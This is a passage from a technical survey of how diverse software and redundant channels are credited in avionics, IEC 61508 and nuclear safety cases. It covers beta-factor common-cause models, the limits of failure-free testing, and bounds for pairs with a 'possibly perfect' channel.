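The different computers proved useful at least once in the first 1.5 million flight hours. An air conditioning failure, combined with a batch of components that could not withstand the required temperatures, disabled both ELACs, and the SECs kept control. The cause was a hardware weakness, so the event is good evidence for using different equipment but little evidence of how often different programs fail together.

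Airbus developed all four programs to Level 1 of DO-178A, the strictest level at the time, and treated the differences between them as an additional precaution, not as a reason to do less work on software quality. The aircraft also had a mechanical backup for pitch and yaw, but Airbus took no credit for it when setting the safety objectives for the electrical system.

Boeing gave the 777 three identical primary flight computers. Each contained three computing lanes with different processors, made by Intel, Motorola and AMD. The lanes used the same programming language, Ada, but their processors needed different compilers. The system selected the middle of the available output values, so one extreme value could not control the aircraft.

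Ashmore and colleagues write that separate teams developed the 777's software for each lane, but Salako and Strigini report that Boeing decided against diverse application software. Either way, most of the difference between the lanes came from their processors and compilers. In an earlier project, the 7J7, Boeing's separate teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence.

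The 777's flight computers had a target of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for failures that could prevent safe flight and landing. Boeing did not reach this figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of different programs. According to Ashmore and colleagues, neither manufacturer made any specific claim, numerical or otherwise, about how well software diversity worked.

They conclude that software diversity cannot be relied on to protect against common software failures. This is sensible advice for someone who has to justify a system, but the two aircraft do not show that diversity is ineffective. Neither manufacturer relied on it for certification credit, so neither had to measure how many failures it prevented.

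### Judging protection without a number

Since neither the standards nor these aircraft provided an agreed way to assess protection, Ashmore and colleagues proposed eleven criteria in their survey for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group. One criterion concerns the quality of the development process, five concern the conditions that might trigger a failure, and five concern the output that follows. For each criterion, they judged which of eight approaches would bring a moderate or significant benefit.

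Their ratings suggest that software diversity protects much better against some failures than others. The table lists six of the criteria. "Data diversity" means giving copies of a program different inputs, such as readings from sensors in different places.

| Type of failure | Benefit of software diversity | Approaches with significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by a particular sequence of events | Significant | Data diversity, software diversity |
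| Triggered by a specific pattern of input bits | None listed | Data diversity |
| Triggered by a brief, unusual condition | Moderate | Failure detection, failure recovery |
| Triggered by a lasting, unusual condition | Moderate | Extensive testing |
| Undetected wrong output from one program | Significant | Data diversity, software diversity |
| Undetected wrong output from every program | Moderate | Extensive testing |

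The last row matters most for a claim of independence. If every program gives a wrong answer and no one detects it, comparing their outputs may show nothing unusual. Ashmore and colleagues expect diversity to provide only limited help here, and suggest that software engineers and experts in the aircraft's operation work together to test a wide range of unusual situations.

One such brief condition occurs when an aircraft passes through the speed of sound. On one thoroughly tested military aircraft, every computer failed and restarted at Mach 1. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast through the interruption, and the pilot did not notice. A quick restart can be enough then, but it would not help if the aircraft stayed in the condition that caused the failure.

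The ratings are subjective, and Ashmore and colleagues warn against using them in an algorithm. They are most useful for finding gaps. For example, a designer who has paid for two programs but done little testing in unusual conditions can see from the ratings that an important weakness remains.

### Whether rigour predicts reliability

One objection to development assurance is that following a process does not show how often the finished program fails. In DO-178B, Level A has only one more objective than Level B, although it also requires people outside the development team to do more of the work. The corresponding reliability targets differ by a factor of 100, and no one has shown that the extra work makes software a hundred times more reliable.

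Regulators can reply that they never assigned the software a failure rate, but this only partly answers the objection. If a safety assessment reaches 10⁻⁹ by adding up hardware failures alone, that total describes the whole system only when software failures are rare enough to ignore. Regulators rely on level A to make them that rare.

Rushby offers a way to connect rigour with reliability, using an idea from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. A program is perfect in this sense if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but good evidence of correctness can make it more likely. For a system that acts on demand, Rushby gives this simplified bound:

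P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, given that it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators in effect assume that the program is imperfect, which sets the first term to 1, and ask for tests to show that the second is small, typically below 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, which sets the second term to 1, and use development assurance to make imperfection unlikely. More rigorous development could therefore reduce the chance of failure even though it doesn't measure a failure rate.

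The service record gives this view some support. When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. If this record meant that level A software failed less than once in 10⁹ hours, the probability of imperfection would also have to be about 10⁻⁹, and Rushby doubted DO-178B could achieve this. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several other incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than 10⁹ hours. Rushby thought the true failure rate of recent software might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse.

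Aircraft makers also test their complete systems extensively, although they take no credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing keeps the failure probability of an imperfect program below 10⁻³, the development process would need to reduce the probability of imperfection only to 10⁻⁴:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

These rough estimates show how a good safety record could coexist with development assurance much weaker than 10⁻⁹. The triple computer failure on an A330 at Taipei in 2020 is consistent with them. One such event in about 8.7 million flights is roughly 10⁻⁷ per flight, although a single event leaves the true rate very uncertain.

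The record also does not show how much the standard contributed. Rushby notes that aircraft makers have long experience, change their designs slowly, supervise their suppliers closely and learn from thorough accident investigations. Any of these could explain much of the good record, and companies do not publish the internal data that researchers would need to separate their effects. A direct test would compare the failure rates of similar programs developed to different levels.

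Rushby found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from mistakes in the requirements, and none from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, later fit this pattern. The design allowed the flight control software to act on a single sensor, and false readings from that sensor made it repeatedly push the nose down.

A second program written from the same requirements therefore probably would not have prevented many of the known failures. Incident reports may understate its value, since they would not normally include a programming mistake that a dissimilar version had masked. Even so, an aircraft maker with a limited budget would probably gain more from functional independence, or from checking the requirements, than from a second implementation of them.

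## IEC 61508: one level of credit and the beta factor

IEC 61508 limits the credit for diverse software to one level of rigour, much as avionics practice does. The standard also includes a method, called the beta factor, for estimating how often redundant channels fail together. Engineers sometimes apply it to software, although it was designed for hardware.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508 in 1998, and committees can adapt it for particular industries. The current edition is the second, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

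### Integrity levels and systematic capability

The owner of a plant first decides how dependable each safety function must be and assigns it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts on demand, each level covers a tenfold range of the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

| SIL | Target pfd |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

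The IEC sets 10⁻⁵ as the lowest pfd anyone can claim for a single system, although it accepts that a simple system might do better. The limit covers the two-channel shutdown system, because a single system can have several channels. Its owner could not multiply the two channels' pfds of 10⁻³ and claim 10⁻⁶.

Under the standard, engineers calculate a pfd for random hardware failures, but IEC considers the probability of systematic failures generally impossible to quantify. Developers address systematic faults by following practices that become stricter at each higher SIL. If they meet all the requirements, they may claim that the function achieves its target, even though nobody has measured how often the software fails.

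Systematic capability (SC) uses the same scale to express confidence that a single element, such as a sensor or a program, meets the systematic requirements of the corresponding SIL when used according to its safety manual. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) gives the example of a temperature transmitter rated SC 2, whose measurements are suitable for a SIL 2 function as far as design mistakes are concerned. Developers can earn the rating by following the prescribed lifecycle or by showing from operating experience that the element is proven in use, and there is a separate route for existing software. Like an avionics development assurance level, the rating does not give a failure rate.

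### One level for a pair

Clause 7.4.3 of Part 2 covers combining elements. Kenexis explains that it applies when a systematic fault in one element causes the safety function to fail only in combination with a second systematic fault in another element. If both elements have capability SC N and are sufficiently independent, engineers may treat the combination as SC N+1.

Suppose separate teams develop the shutdown system's two programs to SC 2. Each program alone could support a SIL 2 function, with a pfd no lower than 10⁻³. If the owner can show sufficient independence, the pair counts as SC 3 and can support a SIL 3 function, with a pfd as low as 10⁻⁴. The second program therefore lowers the best pfd the owner can claim by a factor of ten.

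| Elements combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one SC 2 program | SC 2 |
| An SC 1 program and an SC 2 program, independent | SC 2 |
| Two independent SC 2 programs | SC 3 |
| Three independent SC 2 programs | SC 3 |
| Two pairs of SC 2 programs, all independent | SC 3 |

The second row follows from Reeve's version of the rule, which adds one level to the lowest capability in the combination. The weaker program in that row adds no credit because the stronger one was already at SC 2.

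A third SC 2 program earns no further level because the limit of N+1 applies however many elements the owner combines. Microchip's *Rationale*, a chip maker's guide to designing safety systems, notes that engineers may combine an element in this way only once, so two pairs of SC 2 programs, each pair rated SC 3, cannot be combined to reach SC 4. To reach SC 4, the owner would need two independent programs, each developed to SC 3.

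Extra hardware can earn more than one level. Reeve describes a subsystem of three elements that still works after two of them have failed. The best of the three has hardware suitable for SIL 2, and surviving two failures adds two levels, so the hardware rules would allow SIL 4. But the lowest systematic capability among the elements is SC 2, which can rise only to SC 3. The lower result applies, so the subsystem is suitable for SIL 3.

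The rule may not save an owner much money. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites expert estimates that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 can double the cost of development. If so, two SC 2 programs cost about as much as one SC 3 program, and the owner must also pay to show that the two are independent. Running the SC 3 program on both computers would earn the same systematic capability. The choice then depends on whether the owner trusts rigorous development more than the differences between two less rigorously developed programs.

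### What counts as sufficient independence

The owner has to justify independence with a common cause failure analysis. According to Kenexis, this analysis must show that the elements are unlikely enough to interfere with each other, or to suffer together from their environment, given the SIL of the function. The standard does not define "enough" with a number. A note to the clause suggests four approaches:

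- Use functional diversity.
- Use different types of equipment.
- Avoid common parts and services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make every channel fail dangerously.
- Avoid common procedures for operation, maintenance and testing.

The note concerns hardware. Apart from functional diversity, its advice does little to stop two programs from failing on the same demands. Kenexis is sceptical of the whole approach and disagrees with experts who call systematic failures "unlikely" only because the devices are diverse.

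Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, lists development techniques and grades each one by SIL. If developers leave out a "highly recommended" technique, they have to document and justify the decision. Analog Devices' *Is Implementing Diverse Software Worth the Effort?* reports that the table for software architecture lists four kinds of diverse design. Two add a separate program that monitors the main one, either on the same computer or on another. The other two add a second program that also performs the safety function, written from either the same specification or a different one.

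Another table lists common cause failure analysis of the software as recommended at SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. An owner who wants to claim SC 3 for a pair of SC 2 programs would therefore need a good reason to omit this analysis, even if the hardware analysis was thorough.

Analog Devices suggests dealing with shared tools by using different ones, or ones good enough for the SIL of the combined system. Under this suggestion, the owner could keep a single compiler if it was suitable for SIL 3, but the NRC's criteria might not allow that.

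The choice of specification probably matters more. Analog Devices cites figures from Britain's Health and Safety Executive in which very few failures came from design and implementation. It concludes that diverse programs bring little benefit unless their specifications are also diverse.

### How the beta factor works

For hardware, engineers can go beyond counting levels and calculate the joint pfd of two channels. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that is assumed to strike all redundant channels together. If each channel has a pfd of p, then βp of it comes from common causes and (1−β)p from causes that affect only that channel. The pair fails if a common cause occurs, or if both channels happen to fail separately on the same demand:

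P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, this gives

10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² = 10⁻⁴ + 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

In a million demands, channel A fails on 1,000, and about 100 of those failures also strike channel B.

Common causes account for more than 99% of the pair's pfd, so improving one channel hardly helps. Removing 90% of the failures that affect only channel B would lower the pair's pfd by less than 1%. But reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut it to about a ninth.

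| β | Joint pfd when p = 10⁻³ | Compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | The same |
| 0.005 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 times worse |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times worse |
| 0.05 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 51 times worse |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times worse |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 times worse |

The 61508 Association's *Reliability* gives this form of the equation for failures that the system's own diagnostics detect. If failures stay hidden until the next periodic test, and staff test both channels at the same time, the squared term is a third larger, because both channels are most likely to have failed just before a test and least likely just after one. The time since the last test links their failures, much as the difficulty of the demand links the failures of two programs. In the example, this correction changes the total by less than 1%.

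The formula resembles the common cause model used earlier to illustrate the British limit, but its common part is proportional to p. If the owner halves each channel's pfd, the formula also halves the common failures. This may be reasonable for hardware, where better components can reduce both independent and common failures, but it can be wrong for software. More testing might remove mistakes unique to each program but leave a mistake in their shared specification. Common failures would then make up a larger fraction of the total, and an owner who kept the old β would claim more reliability than the system has.

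### The checklist behind the number

The first beta factor model appeared in the nuclear industry in 1974. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat identified 20 versions. Some take β from records of past failures, while others use experts' scores of a system's defences. They found that every version needs some expert judgement. They note that the original model works reasonably well for two channels but predicts lower reliability than experience shows for systems with more, because it assumes that every common-cause failure affects all channels.

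Annex D of Part 6 uses the scoring approach. Engineers answer 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity, simplicity, training and protection from the environment. The questions include whether the two channels' signal cables follow separate routes, whether one channel uses relays and the other electronics, and whether the channels' designers worked without communicating. Each answer earns points, which depend partly on how well diagnostic tests detect failures, and a higher total gives a lower β. Engineers calculate separate β values for detected and undetected failures.

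For a one-out-of-two system, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the computers and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The example's β of 0.1 is therefore the highest value the checklist gives for sensors and twice the highest it gives for computers. Even with a perfect score, β is 0.5% for the computers, so when p is 10⁻³ the pair's failure probability is about six times the value obtained by multiplication.

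Microchip's guide explains the one-level rule but omits even this correction. It assumes that redundant channels fail independently, with no common cause, and argues that multiplying their failure probabilities drastically reduces the chance of joint failure.

The points themselves are hard to check. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (2024), by the same three researchers, notes that there is no information on how the values for each question were assigned, which makes it difficult to add new questions. The researchers propose 33 more, mostly about people and programmable controllers, and a different scoring formula. Their longer list includes whether the channels use separately developed software. Their formula also depends on judgement, since it sets the highest possible β at 10% for a company with a strong safety culture and 30% for one with a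 poor culture.

IEC describes Annex D as a method for hardware-related failures, as do Govardhan Rao and colleagues. An owner who wants to apply the resulting β to two programs therefore has to justify doing so separately. Separate cable routes and shielded cabinets earn points because they protect hardware, but they do not stop two programs from mishandling the same event. Two well-separated computers could score a β of 1% while running identical software, and a mistake in that software might make both fail every time.

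The hardware calculation and the rule for systematic capability each limit the SIL a system can support. If each shutdown channel has a hardware pfd of 10⁻³ and the checklist gives a β of 5%, the pair's hardware pfd is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 range. But if the two programs together reach only SC 3, the system can support at most a SIL 3 function. Better separation between the computers would reduce β but would not raise this limit.

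### A beta factor for software

Some researchers have tried to extend the beta factor to software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) studied a reactor trip system with four divisions, each containing two processors of the same type. All eight processors ran the same software, but each division had its own sensors. The researchers estimated that 42.9% of a processor's software failures would affect all eight processors and another 56.8% would affect both processors in its division. The remaining 0.3% would affect one processor alone. For hardware failures, the corresponding estimates were 4.5% and 12.3%.

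Shorthill and colleagues had too little operating data on common software failures to base these figures on failure counts, so they adapted a 1987 scoring scheme that was also a basis for the hardware method in IEC 61508. Reliability engineers had chosen that scheme's weights, and its highest possible β was about 0.3. Shorthill and colleagues gave more weight to diversity and input similarity, and widened the range of possible β values to 0.001 to 0.999. They observe that common failures dominate their results, as they had assumed for a system with no software diversity. This shows that the scoring works as they intended, but it is not independent evidence that the figures are right.

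Under the new weights, changing the diversity score from none to complete while keeping every other score the same would reduce the β for all eight processors from 0.43 to 0.19. Nobody has tested that reduction against the failures of real programs. The method is limited to similar components with equal failure probabilities, so it does not yet cover two different programs. Shorthill and colleagues leave other cases to future work.

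A single β may not describe such a pair. When two of Knight and Leveson's programs shared a mistake about straight lines, their common failures made up 16% of one program's failures from that mistake and 100% of the other's. An engineer would have to choose which program's pfd to multiply by β, and the beta factor model has no rule for choosing because it assumes that the channels are alike.

Estimates of β for digital systems also differ widely. The average pair of programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment had a β of just under 2%. EPRI suggested 5% for digital components, and Shorthill and colleagues calculated 43% for identical software across a whole system. These estimates are compatible because they describe different things, but an owner looking for a published value could choose any of them. For two channels that each have a pfd of 10⁻³, that choice could change the joint pfd by up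 to about twentyfold.

### Why one level, and what the third edition changes

IEC says it based its requirements for systematic faults on practical experience and judgement because nobody can generally quantify how likely such failures are. This explains why the credit for diversity is a level of confidence instead of a calculated probability, but not why it is exactly one level.

Engineers have had to infer the rest. The Analog Devices article speculates that the committee was worried about hidden common causes, such as shared tools, because the person who combines two elements may not know how each was developed. The article suggests that a company developing both programs from scratch might be able to do better, but the rule as Reeve describes it has no such exception. The worry would also explain why a third program earns no further credit, since it may share the same hidden causes.

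ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, allows more than one level of credit. It has four levels from A to D, with D the strictest. Microchip reports that engineers may divide a level D requirement between two independent elements at level B, two levels lower. IEC 61508 allows only one level of credit, so two SC 2 elements could not support a SIL 4 function.

IEC had not published the third edition by mid-November 2026. The final vote on Part 2 closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The list of significant changes from IEC (2026) includes a clearer distinction between a function's required SIL and the systematic capability its elements achieve, but does not mention a change to the one-level rule. The committee draft from IEC (2025) also kept a clause on combining elements to achieve the required systematic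 capability, so the rule will probably remain.

The new edition adds requirements on common cause failures in an annex. In the draft, this annex sets out a method of analysis and lists possible causes. An owner with two SC 2 programs would probably still earn one level of credit, but might need better evidence that the programs are independent.

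## What testing and proof can add to a claim for two channels

The limits in nuclear practice, avionics and IEC 61508 apply to whole classes of system. An owner who wants a figure for one pair of channels needs evidence about that pair, mostly from tests or from a proof that a channel's design is correct. Either can support a useful figure, though usually a less impressive one than multiplying the two channels' pfds would give.

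### Failure-free testing

A system with a pfd of p handles one randomly chosen demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is no worse than p, the owner runs enough tests that a worse system would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all. For any confidence level c, this means

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 99% confidence, n is roughly 4.6 divided by p.

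| Claimed pfd | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 320 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 9 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

Faster computers have made it practical to run more tests. Littlewood and Povyakalo note that in the 1990s only about a tenth of the tests needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁴ were feasible for Sizewell B's protection software, whereas the UK EPR assessment could include 50,000 tests.

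The owner can also test the two channels as one system, giving both the same demands and counting only the failures they share. This avoids the question of independence, because any demands that make both programs fail will show up as failures of the pair, at the rate they would occur in the plant.

The pair has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. With a true pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴, it would pass all 46,000 tests only 1% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it needs a pfd of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

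### Conditions the tests must meet

The tests have to include each kind of demand as often as it would occur at the plant. For a shutdown system, this may require a simulator that reproduces how temperature and pressure change during an accident, and engineers have to validate the simulator too. If the tests leave out a kind of event that makes up one in a thousand real demands, and the program always mishandles it, the program could pass any number of tests and still have a pfd of 10⁻³.

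The owner also needs a reliable way to recognise a failure, which engineers call an oracle. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 46,000 clean results support a pfd of only 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The software must not change during or after the tests. If developers fix a fault that a test reveals, they have a new program and the count starts again. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, explains why assessors cannot relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly lower confidence in return. Software contains many abrupt decision points, so a slight change in how people use it can produce completely different behaviour.

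The formula also assumes that one test result has no bearing on the next. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give an example in which an assessor allows a 5% chance that this is wrong and successes tend to cluster. As successes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ rises at first but eventually falls towards zero.

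This odd result makes sense because a long enough series of independent tests would expose almost any fallible program, even a good one. But if the test results are perfectly correlated, a program with a pfd slightly worse than 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. After an extremely long run of successes, the assessor has to consider whether the tests are too easy or the oracle is missing failures, and running more of the same tests would not answer that question.

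### The limits of ultra-reliability claims

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates required of some systems. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, without a failure. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would still need more than fifty years, during which nobody could change the software.

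Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone who begins with no strong opinion about a system, and then sees it work for a thousand hours, should give only about even odds that it will work for another thousand. Past success is therefore good evidence about a much shorter period of future use, but poor evidence about a much longer one.

Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models predict future failures from how quickly developers have been finding and fixing faults, but at these levels they also need far too much testing. Multiplying the failure rates of several versions does not help either, because measuring how often the versions fail together takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

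Such claims are still made. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) reports a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹ for the UK EPR's combined control and instrumentation safety systems. No feasible amount of testing could support that figure directly, so the case for it must depend on how the systems combine.

### Using partial confidence in independence

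Testing a pair as one system makes no use of the fact that it contains two channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to include this. They ask the assessor for a probability d that the channels fail together more often than independence predicts. If the channels have known pfds p_A and p_B, then before any testing of the pair

P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d) × p_A × p_B + d × min(p_A, p_B)

The last term is there because a one-out-of-two system can never be worse than its better channel.

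For the two-channel shutdown system, with a pfd of 10⁻³ for each channel and a doubt of 10%, the bound is about 10⁻⁴. If the pair then passes 2,000 tests, the bound falls to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the doubt to below 4%. The owner cannot reach 10⁻⁶ this way, because 10⁻⁶ is the product of the two pfds and allows for no doubt.

Better channels would leave some room. If each has a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the product is 10⁻⁸, and the assessor could accept a claim of 10⁻⁶ under these conditions:

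| Failure-free tests of the pair | Largest acceptable doubt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 23% |

Even 100,000 tests is far fewer than the 4.6 million that a direct demonstration would take. The reduction comes from the assessor's opinion about dependence, and there is little evidence to base that opinion on. Littlewood and Povyakalo looked at 162 pairs of programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment and found that, for 139 of them, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the pair was no worse than independent. This suggests a doubt of about 14% about the hypothesis. But failing to reject a hypothesis does not establish it, and those programs were not comparable to reactor software.

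Littlewood and Povyakalo think their method may be most useful for challenging claims. A regulator could calculate how small the doubt must be to justify the owner's figure, then ask what evidence makes it that small. If the calculation gives 2.6%, a list of differences between the programming teams would probably not be enough evidence.

### When one channel may be perfect

Some pairs of channels allow a different argument, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* from one author's work on Sizewell B. The plant's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The secondary system is hardwired and much simpler, and an assessor might believe, without being certain, that it contains no design mistake that could ever stop it from protecting the reactor.

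Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", in the same sense of perfection that Rushby applied to flight software. Let p_A be the pfd of the complex channel A, and let q_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. If B fails on a demand, it must be imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × q_B

The inequality is cautious because we assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The equality holds because B's imperfection is a property of the whole channel, fixed before any demand arrives. If we know p_A, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make A more likely to fail on the next demand.

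We cannot multiply two pfds in this way because the difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B can rise and fall together from one demand to the next. The probability that B is imperfect is the same for every demand, so it cannot vary with θ_A.

Suppose A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If a hundred teams built channel B by the same process, we would expect about 99 perfect channels and one imperfect one. Over a million demands each, the pairs with a perfect B would never fail, while the other pair might fail 1,000 times. The average is 10 failures per pair, or a pfd of 10⁻⁵. But an owner with only one channel B has a pair whose actual pfd is either zero or some value up to 10⁻³, and does not know which.

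Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for mistakes that could affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. They assume that such a mistake would make the system fail on every demand:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × q_B

With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and q_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Here p_A and q_B are the assessor's averages, assuming that no common mistake exists.

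The bound covers only design mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity, so the owner of a relay-based backup would have to add the chance that a relay sticks. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* gives another bound for a pair with one software channel and one hardware-only channel. This bound uses the software's pfd and information about how the hardware's chance of failure varies between demands. Engineers are more likely to have that information about hardware than about software.

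A similar argument applies to an aircraft computer with a simple monitor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this argument could give a formal basis for the avionics rule that pairs a level C computer with a level A monitor. The monitor must also avoid false alarms. No second channel protects against these, so the monitor's designers may need much stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed failures.

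### Evidence that a channel is perfect

The best evidence for perfection is a very simple design, a precise specification of what safety requires, a computer-checked proof that the design meets it, and a test record with no failures. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of q_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

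Testing may add less than one would hope. Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case, even an endless run of successes does not increase confidence that a channel is perfect, because a channel with an extremely small pfd would produce the same run. They therefore proposed a weaker standard, "quasi-perfection", which requires only that the channel's pfd is below some small value ε. If q_B is now the probability that B misses this standard, the bound becomes

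P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − q_B) + p_A × q_B

Their example is a reactor that expects 100 demands in fifty years. If channel B has a pfd of ε = 10⁻⁴, it has a 99% chance of never failing in that time. With p_A = 10⁻³ and q_B = 10⁻² as before, the bound for the pair is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁶ reduces the bound to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. An owner who wants a low figure therefore needs a much stricter standard for channel B than "unlikely to fail in the plant's lifetime".

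The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software points out that mathematical analysis can check a program only against a reference, such as a specification, which may not describe what nuclear safety requires. Each type of analysis also covers only some properties of a real system, so a proof that the program always calculates the right answer may not show that it does so in time.

### Doubt about both numbers

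The product p_A × q_B is valid if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice, the assessor has only opinions about them, and those opinions may be correlated. Suppose the requirements are equally likely to be clear or confusing. If they are clear, p_A is 10⁻⁴ and q_B is 10⁻³. If they are confusing, p_A is 10⁻² and q_B is 10⁻¹. The product of the averages is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, but the average of the products is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, almost twice as high. This is the Eckhardt–Lee problem with uncertainty about the requirements instead of the demand.

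According to the textbook chapter on the method, an assessor's opinions about the two channels are unlikely to be independent, because misread requirements or a shared mechanism could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby agree that this can happen, but argue that such common causes are the only good reason for the opinions to be linked, and that a sufficiently cautious value of C can account for this. They think C might plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, but raise it to 10⁻⁵ to allow for common causes, following the British practice of claim limits.

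This answer is reasonable, but a number chosen by judgement then largely determines the result. If p_A and q_B are both 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸, yet the bound for the pair is slightly above 10⁻⁵. The calculation cannot justify relaxing a claim limit, because its largest term comes from a claim limit.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoided choosing C by calculating the worst result consistent with an assessor's separate beliefs about p_A and q_B, however those beliefs are related. In their main example, the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that q_B is below 10⁻².

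| What else the assessor believes | Bound on the pair's pfd |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| p_A is certainly below 10⁻³ and q_B is certainly below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| The average of the assessor's beliefs about each number is no higher than the claimed figure | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both claimed figures are certainly true | 10⁻⁷ |

The bound of 0.05 is useless for a reactor, but it follows from what the assessor has said. The 5% doubt about A and the 5% doubt about B may concern the same possibility, and the assessor has not ruled out that both channels would then have a failure probability of 1. A little more knowledge improves the bound greatly, so it is worth asking assessors how unreliable each channel could be if their main claim about it were wrong.

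Assessors who know the average and standard deviation of their beliefs about each number can get a safe bound more simply by adding one standard deviation to each average before multiplying. This margin is enough to cover the link between their beliefs about the two numbers, but it does not make it safe to multiply two ordinary pfds.

Another of Littlewood and Povyakalo's results gives a level of confidence instead of an average. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The rule multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts (5% and 10%). Using 10⁻⁸ in a plant's risk calculation on this basis would be a serious mistake, because the remaining 15%, where the pfd may be higher, could contribute far more risk than the 85%.

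### How testing and proof can share an error

An owner might use both testing and proof on the same channel to reduce these doubts, since each can find mistakes that the other misses. But if the engineers who write the proof and those who build the test oracle use the same specification, a mistake in it can mislead both groups. For example, if the specification sets the trip temperature too high, the proof will correctly establish that the program trips at that temperature, and the oracle will mark every late trip as a success.

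The arithmetic resembles that of two channels with a common cause. Suppose each line of argument has a 5% chance of supporting a false claim. If the errors were independent, both would mislead the assessor only 0.25% of the time. If 2 percentage points of each 5% come from the shared specification, the chance that both mislead is about

0.02 + 0.03² ≈ 2.1%

The second argument still more than halves the doubt, but it leaves about eight times as much as multiplication would suggest.

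Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which mistakes of this kind mattered. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled very fast. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its requirements, so a proof that it did would have succeeded.

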